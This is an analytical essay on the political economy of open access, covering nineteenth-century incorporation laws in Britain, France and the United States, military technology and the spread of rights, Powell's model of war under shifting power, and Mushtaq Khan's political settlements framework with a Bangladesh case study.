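In Britain, the Bubble Act of 1720 threatened penalties for any company that acted as a corporation without the permission of Parliament or the crown. A group could ask Parliament for a charter, but established firms usually opposed these requests. In 1824 the backers of a new insurance company, who included Nathan Rothschild and Alexander Baring, persuaded Parliament to end a century-old monopoly on marine insurance. Few applicants had such influential backers. In 1825, 624 companies asked Parliament for charters, and only a few got them.

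Wealthy businessmen kept pressing Parliament, and in 1844 it passed a law that let companies incorporate by registering. A committee under William Gladstone had drafted the law. Banks and railways remained under separate laws. Shareholders were liable for their company's debts until Parliament introduced general limited liability in 1855–56.

Registration also changed British politics, largely by accident. The Reform Act of 1832 required voters to register. Robert Peel, the Conservative leader, saw that an election could depend on who was on the list, and the Conservatives set up local societies to enrol their own supporters. The Whigs had to copy them, and permanent national parties grew out of this competition.

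The French Revolution abolished the old corporations as a form of privilege. From 1808 French law again recognised a full corporation, the *société anonyme*, but each one needed the approval of the Conseil d'État, a council of senior officials. Entrepreneurs who could not get approval often formed limited partnerships, some of which could issue shares. Outside investors in these partnerships had limited liability only if they stayed out of management, which made it easy for managers to cheat them. An 1856 law against such frauds made these partnerships harder to form. In the same year Britain made it easy to register a limited company, and French firms began to register there. France responded in 1863 with a restricted form of limited company, and in 1867 it allowed anyone to form a *société anonyme* by registering it.

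| Place and change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New York, free banking (1838) | 95 banks in January 1837 | 93 new free banks |
| Britain, registration (1844) | About 720 companies with shares traded in London in 1843 | 1,639 provisional registrations within 14 months |
| Britain, general limited liability (1855–56) | 3,942 provisional registrations by 1856 | 4,859 limited companies in the next nine years |
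| France, registration (1867) | An average of 14 corporations a year, 1842–66 | An average of 219 a year, 1868–78 |

These large increases overstate how much new business the laws created. North and colleagues say that Britain went from seven hundred to ten thousand corporations in twenty years. The ten thousand seems to count every registration, including companies that failed or never got beyond the provisional stage. A parliamentary return of 1846 showed that 947 of the registered companies had existed before the law. Some of the new French corporations would probably have been limited partnerships under the old rules.

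### How open were the early American laws?

New England alone chartered about 3,200 corporations between 1800 and 1843, while France created only 642 between 1808 and 1867. Much of this American growth came through special acts, so legislatures could be generous in granting charters. In *Corporation Law and the Shift toward Open Access in the Antebellum United States*, Hilt (2017) examined the general laws for manufacturers that states passed up to 1860. He found that some of these laws strictly limited who could incorporate, and that states without a general law tended to be unusually willing to grant special charters. A manufacturer might therefore have found it easier to incorporate in a state without a general law than in one with a strict law.

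Wallis later returned to the subject with the economic historian Naomi Lamoreaux in *States, Not Nation* (The Panorama, 2021), which argues that general incorporation laws by themselves did little to stop legislatures from granting special charters. It credits the change to constitutional revisions that began with Indiana in 1851 and spread to almost all the other states over the following decades. The wording of the constitutions helps to explain why. Wisconsin's, adopted in 1848, still allowed a special charter when the legislature judged that a general law would not serve the purpose, so a favoured company with enough friends in the legislature could get one. Ohio's, adopted in 1851, banned special acts of incorporation outright.

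Even strict general laws did not end economic privilege. According to a research brief from the Cato Institute (2020), they gave a great many small and medium-sized firms the advantages of incorporation but did not stop railroads from gaining market power. Most states responded with commissions to limit railroad rates and with antitrust laws. Before the reforms, businesspeople had lobbied mainly for bills that helped their own firms. Under general laws, a firm that won a concession would usually have to share it with competitors, so lobbying became less rewarding but not pointless.

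Wallis goes further and says that the reforms of the 1840s were the main reason systematic corruption ended in America. This seems too strong. The general laws took away one of the most valuable things politicians could trade for support, but later party machines, such as Tammany Hall in New York City, still relied on public jobs and contracts.

### Elite interest or fear of revolution?

North and colleagues think that elites opened access to protect themselves from each other. Acemoglu and Robinson think that elites gave up power because they feared revolt from below, and they explain why the concession took the form of votes. An elite facing a revolt could promise to tax itself and help the poor, but the crowds know that the elite may stop once the crowds go home. Giving them the vote makes the promise credible because they can then protect the new policies themselves.

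The company laws in Britain and France support North and colleagues' account. Rich people who could not get charters demanded these laws, and French legislators also worried about losing firms to Britain. There is little sign that legislators in either country passed them to calm popular unrest.

The evidence on voting is more mixed. North and colleagues describe the Reform Act of 1832 as a bargain within the elite. It took some or all seats from 86 of the smallest boroughs and gave representation to industrial towns such as Manchester and Birmingham, while most working men still could not vote. But rioters had attacked Bristol and Nottingham after the House of Lords rejected an earlier version of the bill, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said openly that he was reforming to prevent a revolution. He may have bargained with industrialists because he feared what they and the workers might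 do together. North and colleagues accept that popular pressure mattered in the later reforms, but add that the parties were also competing for new voters.

France gave all men the vote in 1848, immediately after a popular uprising overthrew the king. The left then won only 70 to 80 of the 900 seats in the new assembly. The Paris Commune, a second uprising in 1871, instead brought repression. The army killed about 20,000 people, and in 1872 the government banned membership of the socialist International. Republicans who had won power through elections later guaranteed freedom of the press in 1881 and legalised trade unions in 1884. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory can explain the repression, since it holds that elites concede only when using force would be worse for them. The Republicans' decision to let their opponents organise fits the theory of North and colleagues better.

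Neither explanation fits the American company laws very well. Most white men could already vote, so elites had no large group of excluded white workers to placate. The voters who ratified the new constitutions were hardly an elite, and they were restricting their own representatives. Rhode Island is a partial exception, because its new constitution widened the vote after an armed rebellion in 1842.

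### Whom the laws left out

Critics can reasonably ask in what sense the United States had open access in 1850. About one American in seven lived in slavery and could not legally own property, including a company. Virginia's constitution of that time promised "equal and uniform" taxation and, in the same sentence, treated slaves as a kind of property. Under the common law, a married woman could not normally make contracts in her own name, and her husband controlled most of what she owned.

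North and colleagues argue that open access does not have to be universal. A "sufficiently large" part of the population must be able to form organisations at will, but they do not say how large. They also write that British elites created equal rights "for themselves" in 1832 and 1844. "Open" therefore describes the terms on which people within a category get access and does not specify how large the category must be. This use is coherent, but it makes an open access order hard to distinguish from a limited access order with a large elite. It would be clearer to ask separately whether access follows a general rule and whom the rule covers. In the United States of 1850, access largely followed general rules, but those rules excluded much of the population.

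North and colleagues also claim that rights spread quickly to larger groups once a society defines and enforces them for its citizens. British women did not get the vote on the same terms as men until 1928, 96 years after the first Reform Act. In the United States, slavery ended only after a civil war, and southern states then kept most of their Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. The more modest claim that impersonal rules make rights easier to extend is more plausible, because a legislature that is willing to include more people can add them to a category without designing a new set of privileges for them.

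Colonial rule could also open the economy without opening politics. British India's company registration law of 1850 let Indian merchants form companies, but they could not vote out the government that wrote it.

In 1832 Georgia distributed the land of the Cherokee, a Native American nation, to its own white residents by lottery. The Supreme Court ruled that year that the state had no authority over Cherokee territory, but the US Army removed most of the Cherokee in 1838. The lottery was fairly impersonal, since a friend of the governor had no better odds than any other entrant. Georgia's voters were sharing out stolen land under a general rule. Because so many of them stood to gain, a Cherokee farmer had less hope of finding allies among them than he might have had if the land had gone to a few favourites.

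## When military technology changes who can fight

In 1814 several hundred Cherokee warriors helped Andrew Jackson defeat a hostile faction of the Creek nation at Horseshoe Bend. By the time Jackson became president fifteen years later, the United States had little use for Cherokee allies and could easily have beaten them in a war, and he pressed for the Cherokees' removal. Their experience fits an old hypothesis that governments grant rights to people whose help they need in war and may withdraw those rights when the need passes.

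The sociologist Stanislav Andreski gave the hypothesis its best-known form in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). He called the share of a population that a state uses in its wars the military participation ratio, and he expected societies with a high ratio to be more equal. He wrote that military organisation shapes society "mainly by determining the distribution of naked power" (quoted in Liberty and Power, *Stanislav Andreski*, 2005). In the terms of the theory of limited access orders, a weapon that only a few people can afford makes those few an elite who will expect rents. If a state can win only with millions of soldiers, the dominant coalition has to offer them something.

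The ratio leaves out people who pay for wars without fighting in them, as Parliament's taxpayers did. A government may also depend on soldiers who cannot bargain with it because their officers can punish anyone who tries.

### Armoured cavalry and feudal lords

In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the historian Lynn White Jr. argued that the stirrup gave rise to feudal lords. A rider braced in stirrups can hold a lance under his arm and strike with the combined weight of man and horse. White thought that stirrups reached the Franks, who ruled much of western Europe, in the early eighth century, and that their leader Charles Martel saw their military value. A horse and armour cost about as much as twenty oxen, so Martel took land from the church and gave it to followers who promised to fight on horseback.

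Historians soon attacked the argument. Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton accused White of technological determinism in a 1963 review, and in 1970 Bernard Bachrach argued that Martel's wars were decided mostly by sieges and infantry. Stirrups are rare in Frankish graves of the period. The Bayeux Tapestry, made more than three centuries after Martel came to power, still shows some horsemen throwing their lances or stabbing overarm. Chinese cavalry had stirrups by the fifth century, but China did not develop lords of the European kind as a result.

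Fighting equipment was expensive with or without stirrups, and its cost was already narrowing military service towards people with land by 808. That year, an order by Martel's grandson Charlemagne required a free man with four farms to serve at his own expense and let poorer men pool their resources to equip one of their number. But rulers paid their horsemen in land because they could not collect enough tax to pay them in money, so the cost of weapons alone does not explain feudal property.

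### Gunpowder, forts and the need for money

After 1400, cannon could knock down in hours a medieval wall that had once withstood a year-long siege. Italian engineers responded with low earthen bulwarks faced in brick, which could absorb the shot but were extremely expensive. Mangini and Petroff (2022) argue in *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation* that small polities could not pay for such defences alone and had to ally or merge. Alliances tended to work badly because interior cities left the border cities to bear the cost. Similarly, a lord with an old castle could not hold it against the king's guns or afford a new one.

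Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, model how rulers respond when money starts to decide wars. Two rulers can each raise more revenue by taking tax collection away from local power holders, but they have to buy them off or fight them. If money matters little in battle, a poor ruler has a fair chance of capturing a rich one's revenue, so neither gains much from building a tax system. If money matters a lot, a ruler with few internal rivals centralises and attacks, while a ruler with many gives up on centralising because he would probably lose anyway.

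To test this, they collected 374 European battles fought between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650 the richer side won less than half the time, partly because some battles were draws, and a larger advantage in revenue did not help. After 1650 it won consistently more often, and its chance of victory was up to three times that of the poorer side. Their estimate of how much revenue helped is more than a third larger for the later period. However, the earlier estimate uses only 38 battles, and the later one is significant only at the 10 percent level, so the two are too imprecise to tell apart.

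Taxation diverged much more clearly. Between 1500 and the 1780s, annual tax per head in England rose from about 1.5 days of an urban worker's wage to 15.5, while in the Ottoman Empire it fell from 1.7 to 1.5. Poland's revenue fell from half of England's to a twentieth, and its neighbours divided up the country. Among states with deep internal divisions, the chance that taxes would fall over a fifty-year period rose from 12.5 percent before 1650 to 33 percent afterwards. Gennaioli and Voth do not claim to have shown that military technology caused any of these changes.

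For property, the change favoured people who could lend or pay tax over people whose strength lay in a castle and followers. It did not give taxpayers rights everywhere, because a ruler who needs money can bargain with the people who have it or, if he is strong enough, tax them without their consent. Britain and Prussia both became formidable states. In Britain, Parliament gained from William III's need for money. When Prussia conquered Silesia from Austria in 1740, however, it suppressed the assembly that represented the region's interests, replaced private tax collectors with salaried officials and more than doubled the revenue.

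Costly weapons can also endanger a peace between two armed elites. Suppose A and B each now spend 20 of their joint 100 a year on guns and walls to deter the other, which leaves each with 30. If the winner of a war would no longer need the guns, each could expect 35 from fighting at even odds. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes this as a separate cause of war, in which deterring a rival forever costs more than the expected cost of trying to get rid of him.

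### Mass armies

Before the railway, armies had to bring food and ammunition by cart or live off the surrounding farms, which a large army soon stripped. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) argue in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* that railways removed this limit on army size, and that missiles and other precise long-range weapons later made armies of millions less useful.

Figures for thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 include 443 observations of a country at war in a given year. The average wartime army grew from about 95,000 men in the seventeenth century to 180,000 in the eighteenth, 480,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth. As a share of population, the army stayed between 1.6 and 1.8 percent for the first three centuries, then roughly doubled to 3.4 percent in the twentieth.

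Onorato and colleagues find no significant increase in army size across the great powers after 1789, although historians often credit the French Revolution with inventing the nation in arms. Armies were about two million men larger after 1859, the year France first made major use of railways in a war, and about 1.2 million smaller after 1970. When they account for the length of each country's railways, the 1859 increase largely disappears, and each extra thousand kilometres of track is associated with about 44,000 more soldiers. The two world wars account for much of the increase after 1859, and the evidence for the later decline is thinner because great powers fought few wars after 1970.

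Mass military service cannot explain why access to economic and political organisations first opened in Britain and America. New York's banking law of 1838 and Britain's company law of 1844 came well before the mass armies that travelled by rail, and Britain did not conscript until 1916. In much of Europe, rich men could pay a substitute to serve for them until the later nineteenth century. Military service may, however, help to explain how later governments extended rights to poorer men.

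Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) reproduces the summary of a model by Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni. In the model, rulers who replaced mercenaries with conscripts needed the population to accept the war, so they provided public goods, took less in rents and tried to create a common national identity.

The best direct evidence concerns the vote. In *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) studied 1,371 country-years in which some men still lacked the vote, including 47 extensions of male suffrage. After adjusting for income, urbanisation and other differences, they estimate that a country without conscription had about a 1.5 percent chance of extending male suffrage in any year, whether or not it was at war. With conscription, the chance was 2.3 percent in peacetime and 11.9 percent in wartime.

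Ingesson and colleagues read this as an exchange in which men received the vote for risking their lives. If governments had extended the vote because they feared armed crowds of returning soldiers, conscription should also have led to wider democratic reforms, especially just after wars, but it did not. Conscription also had no clear link with women's suffrage or the risk of coups. The study covers only 47 extensions, and wars disrupt governments in many other ways, so other causes could still explain part of the wartime figure.

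Votes also do not protect every kind of property. Scheve and Stasavage, cited by Ingesson and colleagues, found that governments steeply raised taxes on the rich during the world wars to compensate those who fought. Mass participation thus gave ordinary men more say over property and made the largest fortunes somewhat less secure.

Conscripts did not always get something in return. Muhammad Ali, who governed Egypt for the Ottoman sultan, began conscripting peasants in the early 1820s and built an army of more than 100,000 men from a population of a few million. Many peasants fled or maimed themselves to avoid service. He gave them neither a vote nor secure title to their land, and his officers were mostly Turkish-speaking outsiders who had little reason to take the peasants' side. Egypt had one of the highest participation ratios of its time, so the hypothesis needs the added condition that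 soldiers can act together to refuse service.

### Why a sudden shift is more dangerous than an unequal balance

In the static example, A and B can keep the peace even if A would win 95 fights out of 100, because B will settle for a small share. But peace can fail if they start out equal and both know that A will soon be that strong. A might have ordered cannon that B cannot buy, or expect to replace his soldiers with machines.

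Suppose that B would win half the time this year but only 5 percent of the time from next year on. Future income also has to count now, so let income a year away be worth 0.9 of income today, income two years away 0.81, and so on. At this discount factor, a permanent income of 1 a year is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. If B fights now, he has an even chance of 70 a year for ever:

0.5 × 70 / 0.1 = 350

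If B waits, A can afford to be generous only for one year. From next year, B could expect just 3.5 a year from fighting (5 percent of 70), so A has no need to offer him more. Even if A gives B the entire 100 this year, waiting is worth

100 + 0.9 × (3.5 / 0.1) = 131.5

B therefore attacks. If his chance had been 5 percent all along, fighting would have been worth only 35 to him, and he would have had no reason to start a war.

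The war is wasteful. B would stay peaceful if he could count on 27.8 a year after the shift, and A would do better to pay it, since he would keep 72.2 instead of the 66.5 he would expect from a war. But once A has the cannon he can stop paying, and nobody can make him keep his word.

B's prospects depend on who gets the benefit of avoiding a war after the shift. The figure of 131.5 assumes that A takes all of it. In Powell's analysis, the most a rising side could credibly promise is everything it could not secure for itself by fighting. Here A could secure 66.5 a year, so he could credibly leave B as much as 33.5. Waiting would then be worth 100 + 0.9 × 335, or 401.5, and B would keep the peace. If they split the benefit equally, B would get 18.5 a year after the shift and waiting would be worth 266.5, so he would still fight. War is therefore likely in this example but not inevitable. It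 becomes inevitable only if both men care more about the future, with a discount factor above about 0.977, because then even A's best credible promise is worth less to B than fighting now.

Powell states the general condition in terms of what each side can secure by fighting, added up over all future years. War follows if

δM₁(next year) − M₁(now) > total income − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

Here δ is the discount factor, M₁ is what the rising side can secure, and M₂ is what the declining side can secure. The left side measures how fast power is shifting, and the right side is what the two would save by not fighting. In the example, the left side is 598.5 − 350 = 248.5 and the right side is 1,000 − 700 = 300. This agrees with the finding that a generous enough A could prevent the war.

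The speed of the change matters as much as its size. Suppose that B's chance of winning falls by one percentage point a year and that A still takes the whole benefit of peace. A can then satisfy B this year by paying him 41.3, made up of 35 to match B's present strength and 6.3 to compensate for the point he is about to lose. Next year A pays a little less. After 45 years B's chance has dropped from 50 to 5 percent, just as in the sudden case, but neither man has had a reason to attack. With this year's income, A could cover a one-year drop of at most about 10 points.

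A ruler who asks a lord to hand over his castle creates the same problem. Powell discusses bargains over assets that are sources of strength, such as a mountain pass. The weaker side may keep conceding without a fight if each concession changes its odds of winning only slightly, but it may prefer to fight while it still holds the pass if one concession would change them abruptly. He finds that the change has to be fairly large to cause war when fighting brings heavy losses. With the 30 percent loss in the example, it would have to be about 43 percentage points to make war certain between two very patient rivals.

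### What happened to elites who lost their military role

The calculation assumes that the declining side sees what is coming and can still act. In practice, rulers who planned to do without their old soldiers often tried to surprise them.

| Group | What they lost | What they received or kept |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt's Mamluks, 1811 | Their tax farms and, in most cases, their lives | Nothing |
| Egypt's other tax farmers, by 1814 | The right to collect village taxes | Pensions for life; many also kept some land for life |
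| Ottoman janissaries, 1826 | Their corps and pay, and thousands of lives | Posts for some officers who backed the sultan |
| Ottoman cavalry, 1831 | Grants of village revenue | Pensions or places in new regiments |
| Japan's samurai, 1873–77 | Hereditary stipends and the sole right to bear arms | Government bonds |
| English nobles, from about 1485 | Armed followers and defensible castles | Their estates, seats in Parliament and local offices |

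The Mamluks were soldiers, originally imported as slaves, who had dominated Egypt for centuries. They held many of its tax farms, which let the holder collect a village's taxes and keep part of the proceeds. In March 1811 Muhammad Ali was about to send troops to Arabia, which would have left him weaker against his rivals at home. He invited the leading Mamluks to a ceremony in the Cairo citadel, where his soldiers shut the gates and killed them, and he had others hunted down in the provinces. He then abolished all the tax farms. The remaining holders, including merchants and religious scholars, could not have started a war, and he gave them pensions.

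The janissaries, the Ottoman sultan's infantry, saw the danger. In 1807 they and their allies overthrew Selim III, who was building a separate army on European lines, much as B attacks before A's cannon arrive. His cousin Mahmud II waited until he had won over the artillery, some janissary officers and the leading religious scholars. When he ordered new drill in 1826, the janissaries mutinied again, and he bombarded their barracks and abolished the corps. The old cavalry had long since lost most of its military value, so Mahmud could end its revenue grants in 1831 without a fight and treat its members more gently.

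Japan's samurai were a hereditary warrior class that made up more than 5 percent of the population, and samurai from a few domains led the government that took power in 1868. In 1871 it abolished the domains. It let their lords keep a tenth of the revenue and took over the domains' debts and their retainers' stipends, which became one of its largest expenses. In 1873 the government began conscription and offered samurai with small stipends a lump sum in cash and bonds to give them up. It made the exchange compulsory in 1876.

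The government exchanged hereditary stipends for bonds worth between five and fourteen years' income. Holders of the smallest stipends received the most years and the highest interest rate. A man at the bottom of the scale received 14 years' income at 7 percent, so his interest replaced about 98 percent of his stipend, while at the top, 5 years' income at 5 percent replaced only a quarter. But the government had cut stipends before the exchange, many were too small to live on, and inflation soon reduced the value of the interest. Several groups of samurai rebelled. A largely conscript army defeated the largest rebellion, which involved tens of thousands of men in Satsuma in 1877. Many former lords put their bonds into new banks, which gave them income that depended on the new regime.

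English nobles gave up their private forces over more than a century. Henry VII fined lords who kept unlicensed armed followers, royal artillery made their castles much less useful, and by 1600 few could have raised an army against the crown. Nobles stayed useful to the crown by running the counties, commanding the militia and voting taxes. Individuals who rebelled could still lose their land, as the Earl of Westmorland did after the northern rising of 1569, but the nobility as a whole kept its land, and by 1660 Parliament had made its title to that land more secure.

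The kind of asset seems to explain much of the difference. Tax farms, cavalry grants and stipends were all shares of government revenue, and a ruler with his own officials and soldiers could collect that revenue himself. The holders of these assets lost by the centralisation that Gennaioli and Voth describe. An English estate produced rent from tenants, and the king would have gained less by seizing it, since he would have needed someone else to manage it and would have alarmed every other landowner.

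Having a part in the decision also helped. Japan's ministers were imposing losses on their own class and had reason to soften them, whereas no Mamluk had a say in Muhammad Ali's plans. But a seat in the legislature was not enough. More than twenty English abbots sat in the House of Lords when Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries between 1536 and 1540, yet they lost their land, and lay nobles and gentry bought much of it from the crown.

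The Irish case suggests that land was not inherently secure property. Ireland had the same monarch as England and similar land law, yet the Catholic share of its land fell from about 59 percent in 1641 to about 14 percent in 1703, after two failed wars against English rule. Unlike the English nobles, Catholic landowners had lost their place in the coalition as well as their soldiers, and Protestant settlers were ready to take over their estates.

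## Holding power and political settlements

England and Ireland had similar land law, but it protected English nobles far better than Catholic landowners. To explain such differences in general, the economist Mushtaq Khan argues in *Political Settlements and the Governance of Growth-Enhancing Institutions* (2010) that every institution affects both how much people produce and who gets the proceeds. A limit on fishing preserves a lake's fish whether one family or the whole village owns the lake, but if one family owns it, the other villagers have more reason to poach. People who lose from a rule resist it, so a property right is easy to enforce only if the losers are weak or get enough from it to accept it.

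A group's ability to resist depends on its holding power, meaning how long it can hold out in a conflict and what losses it can bear and inflict. Money, numbers, organisation and a cause that other people think legitimate all help. Poor people may also endure hardship better than rich people who have a lot to lose.

Suppose a miller has a valid deed, but a local party boss wants part of his income and sends forty young men to block the road to the mill. The miller loses 10 a day and has savings of 100, so he can hold out for ten days. The boss spends 2 a day on his men and has 30, so he can hold out for fifteen. Unless a court can clear the road within ten days, the miller does better to pay the boss 3 a day. He keeps his deed, but he has to pay the boss to enforce it.

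Khan defines a political settlement as a combination of institutions and power that fit each other well enough to last. In what he calls a clientelist settlement, much of the holding power belongs to people like the boss, whose strength does not come from legally protected incomes. Khan thinks all developing countries have clientelist settlements. In a capitalist settlement, holding power comes mainly from the profits of legally protected property, so mill owners' taxes can pay for police who clear the road. If many people own productive property, they also share an interest in impartial enforcement. Khan thinks England arguably had a capitalist settlement by the eighteenth century, when it was still largely agricultural.

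### Four kinds of ruling coalition

Politics in a clientelist settlement works through networks in which patrons give their followers jobs, contracts or protection in return for votes and physical force. Most leaders of these networks are richer farmers, shopkeepers, officials or educated people looking for work, and few are big capitalists or poor peasants. Khan classifies ruling coalitions by the strength of the groups they exclude and the strength of the lower-level groups within them.

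| Excluded groups | Lower-level groups | Khan's name | Time horizon | Enforcement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | Potential developmental coalition | Long | Strong | South Korea, 1960s |
| Strong | Weak | Vulnerable authoritarian coalition | Short | Strong at first | Pakistan, 1960s |
| Weak | Strong | Dominant party | Long at first | Weak | India, 1950s and 1960s |
| Strong | Strong | Competitive clientelism | Short | Weak | Bangladesh after 1990 |

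Strong rivals shorten a government's time horizon because it expects to lose office sooner. Consider a port that costs the leaders 10 now and will bring them 3 a year, starting next year, for as long as they stay in power. With a 90 percent chance of keeping power each year, they can expect nine more years in office and a return of 27. At 60 percent, they can expect only a year and a half and a return of 4.5, which is less than the port costs, so they would do better to give the land to a supporter today.

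Strong lower-level groups weaken enforcement because a rule then depends on the cooperation of many people. If a ban on stealing electricity needs all five local bosses to cooperate, and each independently does so nine times out of ten, the ban works 59 percent of the time. If each cooperates half the time, it works 3 percent.

Khan expects most coalitions to drift towards competitive clientelism. A dominant party that admits every powerful group has too many people to satisfy, but if it excludes some, its unhappy members can join the excluded groups. An authoritarian government has a similar problem, though oil income or foreign military support can postpone it.

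Growth also depends on business owners, and Khan's argument challenges the view that they should always be secure. South Korean industrialists were capable but politically weak, partly because many had worked closely with the Japanese during colonial rule, so the state could subsidise them and withdraw the subsidy if they performed badly. In India and Pakistan, owners had allies in powerful factions and kept their subsidies even when they performed badly. A secure subsidy is different from secure property, but an owner with enough influence to protect his factory can often protect his subsidy too.

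### Bangladesh

In *Bangladesh*, a paper for North and colleagues' project on developing countries, Khan (2010) blames the country's two violent partitions on elites who could not agree how to divide rents. The partition of British India in 1947 made the territory the eastern part of Pakistan, and it became independent after a war in 1971.

The Awami League, led by Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, dominated the new state of Bangladesh but could not control its own factions. It nationalised even Bengali-owned companies, and people with political connections looted them. In January 1975 Mujib changed the constitution to create a one-party state. Khan argues that a one-party state gives everyone outside the party a reason to unite against it. Army officers killed Mujib that August.

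General Ziaur Rahman, who became president in 1977, let other parties operate and bargained with their organisers one at a time, offering each a share of rents that reflected the organiser's following. He did not offer the presidency, so his rivals for it had to use force, and officers killed him in 1981. Protests brought down a second military ruler, Hussain Muhammad Ershad, in 1990. Zia's Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) and the Awami League then alternated in office.

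The garment industry started under Zia, only a few years after the government had taken over much of private industry. Nurul Quader Khan, a retired civil servant, founded Desh Garments in 1979 with the South Korean firm Daewoo, which trained its workers. According to Zia Archive's *The Garments Takeoff* (2022), Khan supplied the land and machinery and arranged government support for the rule changes the venture needed. One change let a factory use a foreign buyer's letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay for an order, to buy imported cloth on credit. Another let it store the cloth without paying import duty if it exported the clothes.

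Foreign trade rules created the rent. Under the Multifibre Arrangement, rich countries limited clothing imports from established exporters such as South Korea. Bangladesh was at first exempt from these limits, so its factories could export more freely than Korean ones. Many other poor countries were also exempt but never built a clothing industry, so the rent alone does not explain Bangladesh's success.

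Garment factory owners managed without reliable courts partly because they had political protection. Many had first grown rich through politics, and business groups later kept links with both main parties. A factory also cost between a few hundred thousand and a few million dollars, so an owner was not risking a fortune. Factories may also have been less attractive to seize, since a faction would get the sewing machines but might not keep the foreign orders.

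Bangladesh's garment exports grew from $41.6 million in 1984 to $22.5 billion in 2018 after inflation, according to *Informal Institutions, the RMG Sector, and the Present Challenge of Export Diversification*. That is roughly 20 percent a year. However, the Center for Global Development notes that Bangladesh still concentrates on low-value clothing more than forty years after the industry began, while South Korea moved on to steel, machinery and electronics within about twenty. Khan's explanation is that new industries need temporary support while they learn, and the Bangladeshi state is too weak to take support away from well-connected firms. Informal protection was enough for one fairly simple industry, but this does not show that it could replace secure property in general.

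### The fall of Sheikh Hasina

Competitive clientelism is stable only if the losers of an election expect a fair chance at the next one. In 1996 Bangladesh's parliament put a neutral caretaker government, normally headed by the last retired chief justice, in charge of elections. The system broke down before the election due in 2007, when the BNP government appeared to have manipulated judges' retirement dates to get the caretaker it wanted. After violent street battles, an army-backed emergency government ruled for two years.

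Sheikh Hasina, Mujib's daughter, led the Awami League to victory in the election of December 2008. In 2011, after the Supreme Court ruled against the caretaker system, her parliamentary majority abolished the system. The BNP boycotted the elections of 2014 and 2024 and accused the government of massive fraud in the 2018 election. Bangladesh had moved from competitive clientelism towards something like an authoritarian coalition, although Hasina still relied on strong local bosses.

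In July 2024 students protested against a rule that reserved 30 percent of government jobs for descendants of people who had fought in the 1971 war. Security forces and the ruling party's supporters attacked them, and the UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died. The protesters then demanded that Hasina resign. When the army would not shoot protesters to keep her in office, she fled to India on 5 August.

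The students had little money and no army, but they were willing to bear terrible losses and won wide sympathy, which fits well with the idea of holding power. The army's refusal also mattered, and it fits Singh's argument about soldiers' expectations at least as well as it fits Khan's typology. Hasina had by then governed for fifteen years without a break, longer than any earlier leader of the country, and a theory that authoritarian coalitions are vulnerable gives little indication of how long one will last.

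An interim government led by the economist Muhammad Yunus banned the Awami League's activities in May 2025. In November, the Supreme Court restored the caretaker system for later elections. The BNP won the February 2026 election, in which the Awami League could not take part. If the Awami League still has many followers, its exclusion may create the same problem Hasina faced.

The change of government also showed owners that political protection could end when the government providing it fell. Police arrested Salman F. Rahman, a founder of the Beximco conglomerate and an adviser to Hasina, within days of her fall. Beximco closed many of its garment factories early in 2025. It had large debts as well as ties to Hasina's government, but much of the rest of the industry kept operating.

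### Comparison with limited access orders

Khan agrees with North and colleagues that peace requires rents to match power, but he takes a broader view of the sources of power. They start with people who can use organised violence, while he includes any group that can obstruct a rule and survive the consequences, so a village faction with the right allies may have power in its own district. His account more easily explains why a national government can control its generals and still fail to register a farmer's land.

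Violence is therefore less central for Khan. In *Power, Pacts and Political Settlements* (2018), he argues that India, Pakistan, Nigeria and South Africa have had lasting settlements despite serious internal violence. A settlement breaks down when its main institutions can no longer reproduce themselves, as in East Pakistan in 1971. This definition avoids an arbitrary threshold for how much violence counts as disorder, but makes the moment of breakdown harder to identify.

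North and colleagues see peace as the main benefit of rents in poor countries, and think restricted entry slows growth. Khan thinks some rents speed growth by paying firms to learn, as the clothing quotas did in Bangladesh. The effect on growth depends on whether the firm has to improve to keep the rent.

Khan also doubts that open access explains much. He thinks North and colleagues are really describing capitalist settlements with widely spread property, in which productive owners can pay for the rule of law and have the power to demand it. Gray likewise objects that the open access order serves as an idealised competitive market against which other societies are judged. Khan still expects impersonal enforcement to come with a broad productive economy, though he does not assume every country will reach that point. Neither his account nor the violence trap explains how an economy becomes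 complex while property is still insecure.

### Agreement or distribution of power?

Khan's approach became popular with aid donors, and its vocabulary became less precise as it spread. Gray, Behuria and Buur (2017), in *Studying political settlements in Africa*, describe confusion about its core concepts and methods. In *Towards a Universal Political Settlement Concept* (2018), the political scientist Tim Kelsall, an admirer of the approach, also complained of ambiguity. He wanted to use "settlement" in something like its ordinary sense. By Khan's account, he defined a settlement as an agreement among powerful groups that ends a conflict and sustains institutions whose benefits they find acceptable. Kelsall suggested that it should last at least five years. He used "stalemate" for a situation that groups put up with but would overturn if they could.

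Khan calls a settlement based on agreement between powerful people a "planned order." He objects that this view leaves out the hardest part, which is how the agreement is enforced when nobody is above the people who made it. He instead compares a settlement to a market, whose order results from many people responding to each other without anyone having agreed to the outcome. Powerful groups are also hard to list in advance, because even an army needs allies to govern, and a weak group can become important by joining the right coalition.

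Kelsall and Khan disagree about England after 1688, which Kelsall treats as a model settlement. Khan replies that the Bill of Rights did not end the conflict between Protestants and Catholics, some of whom went on fighting in Ireland. The winners were divided too. Like Pincus and Robinson, Khan stresses the shift in power towards commercial interests, which he attributes partly to William's invasion force of about 15,000 men. Magna Carta, agreed between King John and his barons in 1215, was more clearly a deal to end a conflict, but it collapsed almost at once.

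Khan is right that a signature adds little if the signatories can safely ignore it. But he also says that stability requires groups to hold consistent beliefs about each other's strength, and a public agreement can help create those beliefs. For example, Bangladesh's caretaker system let two parties that distrusted each other transfer power peacefully after the elections of 1996 and 2001, but it failed once an incumbent thought it could get away with cheating. Peace negotiators may put too much faith in a pact, and reformers may be too afraid of disturbing one.

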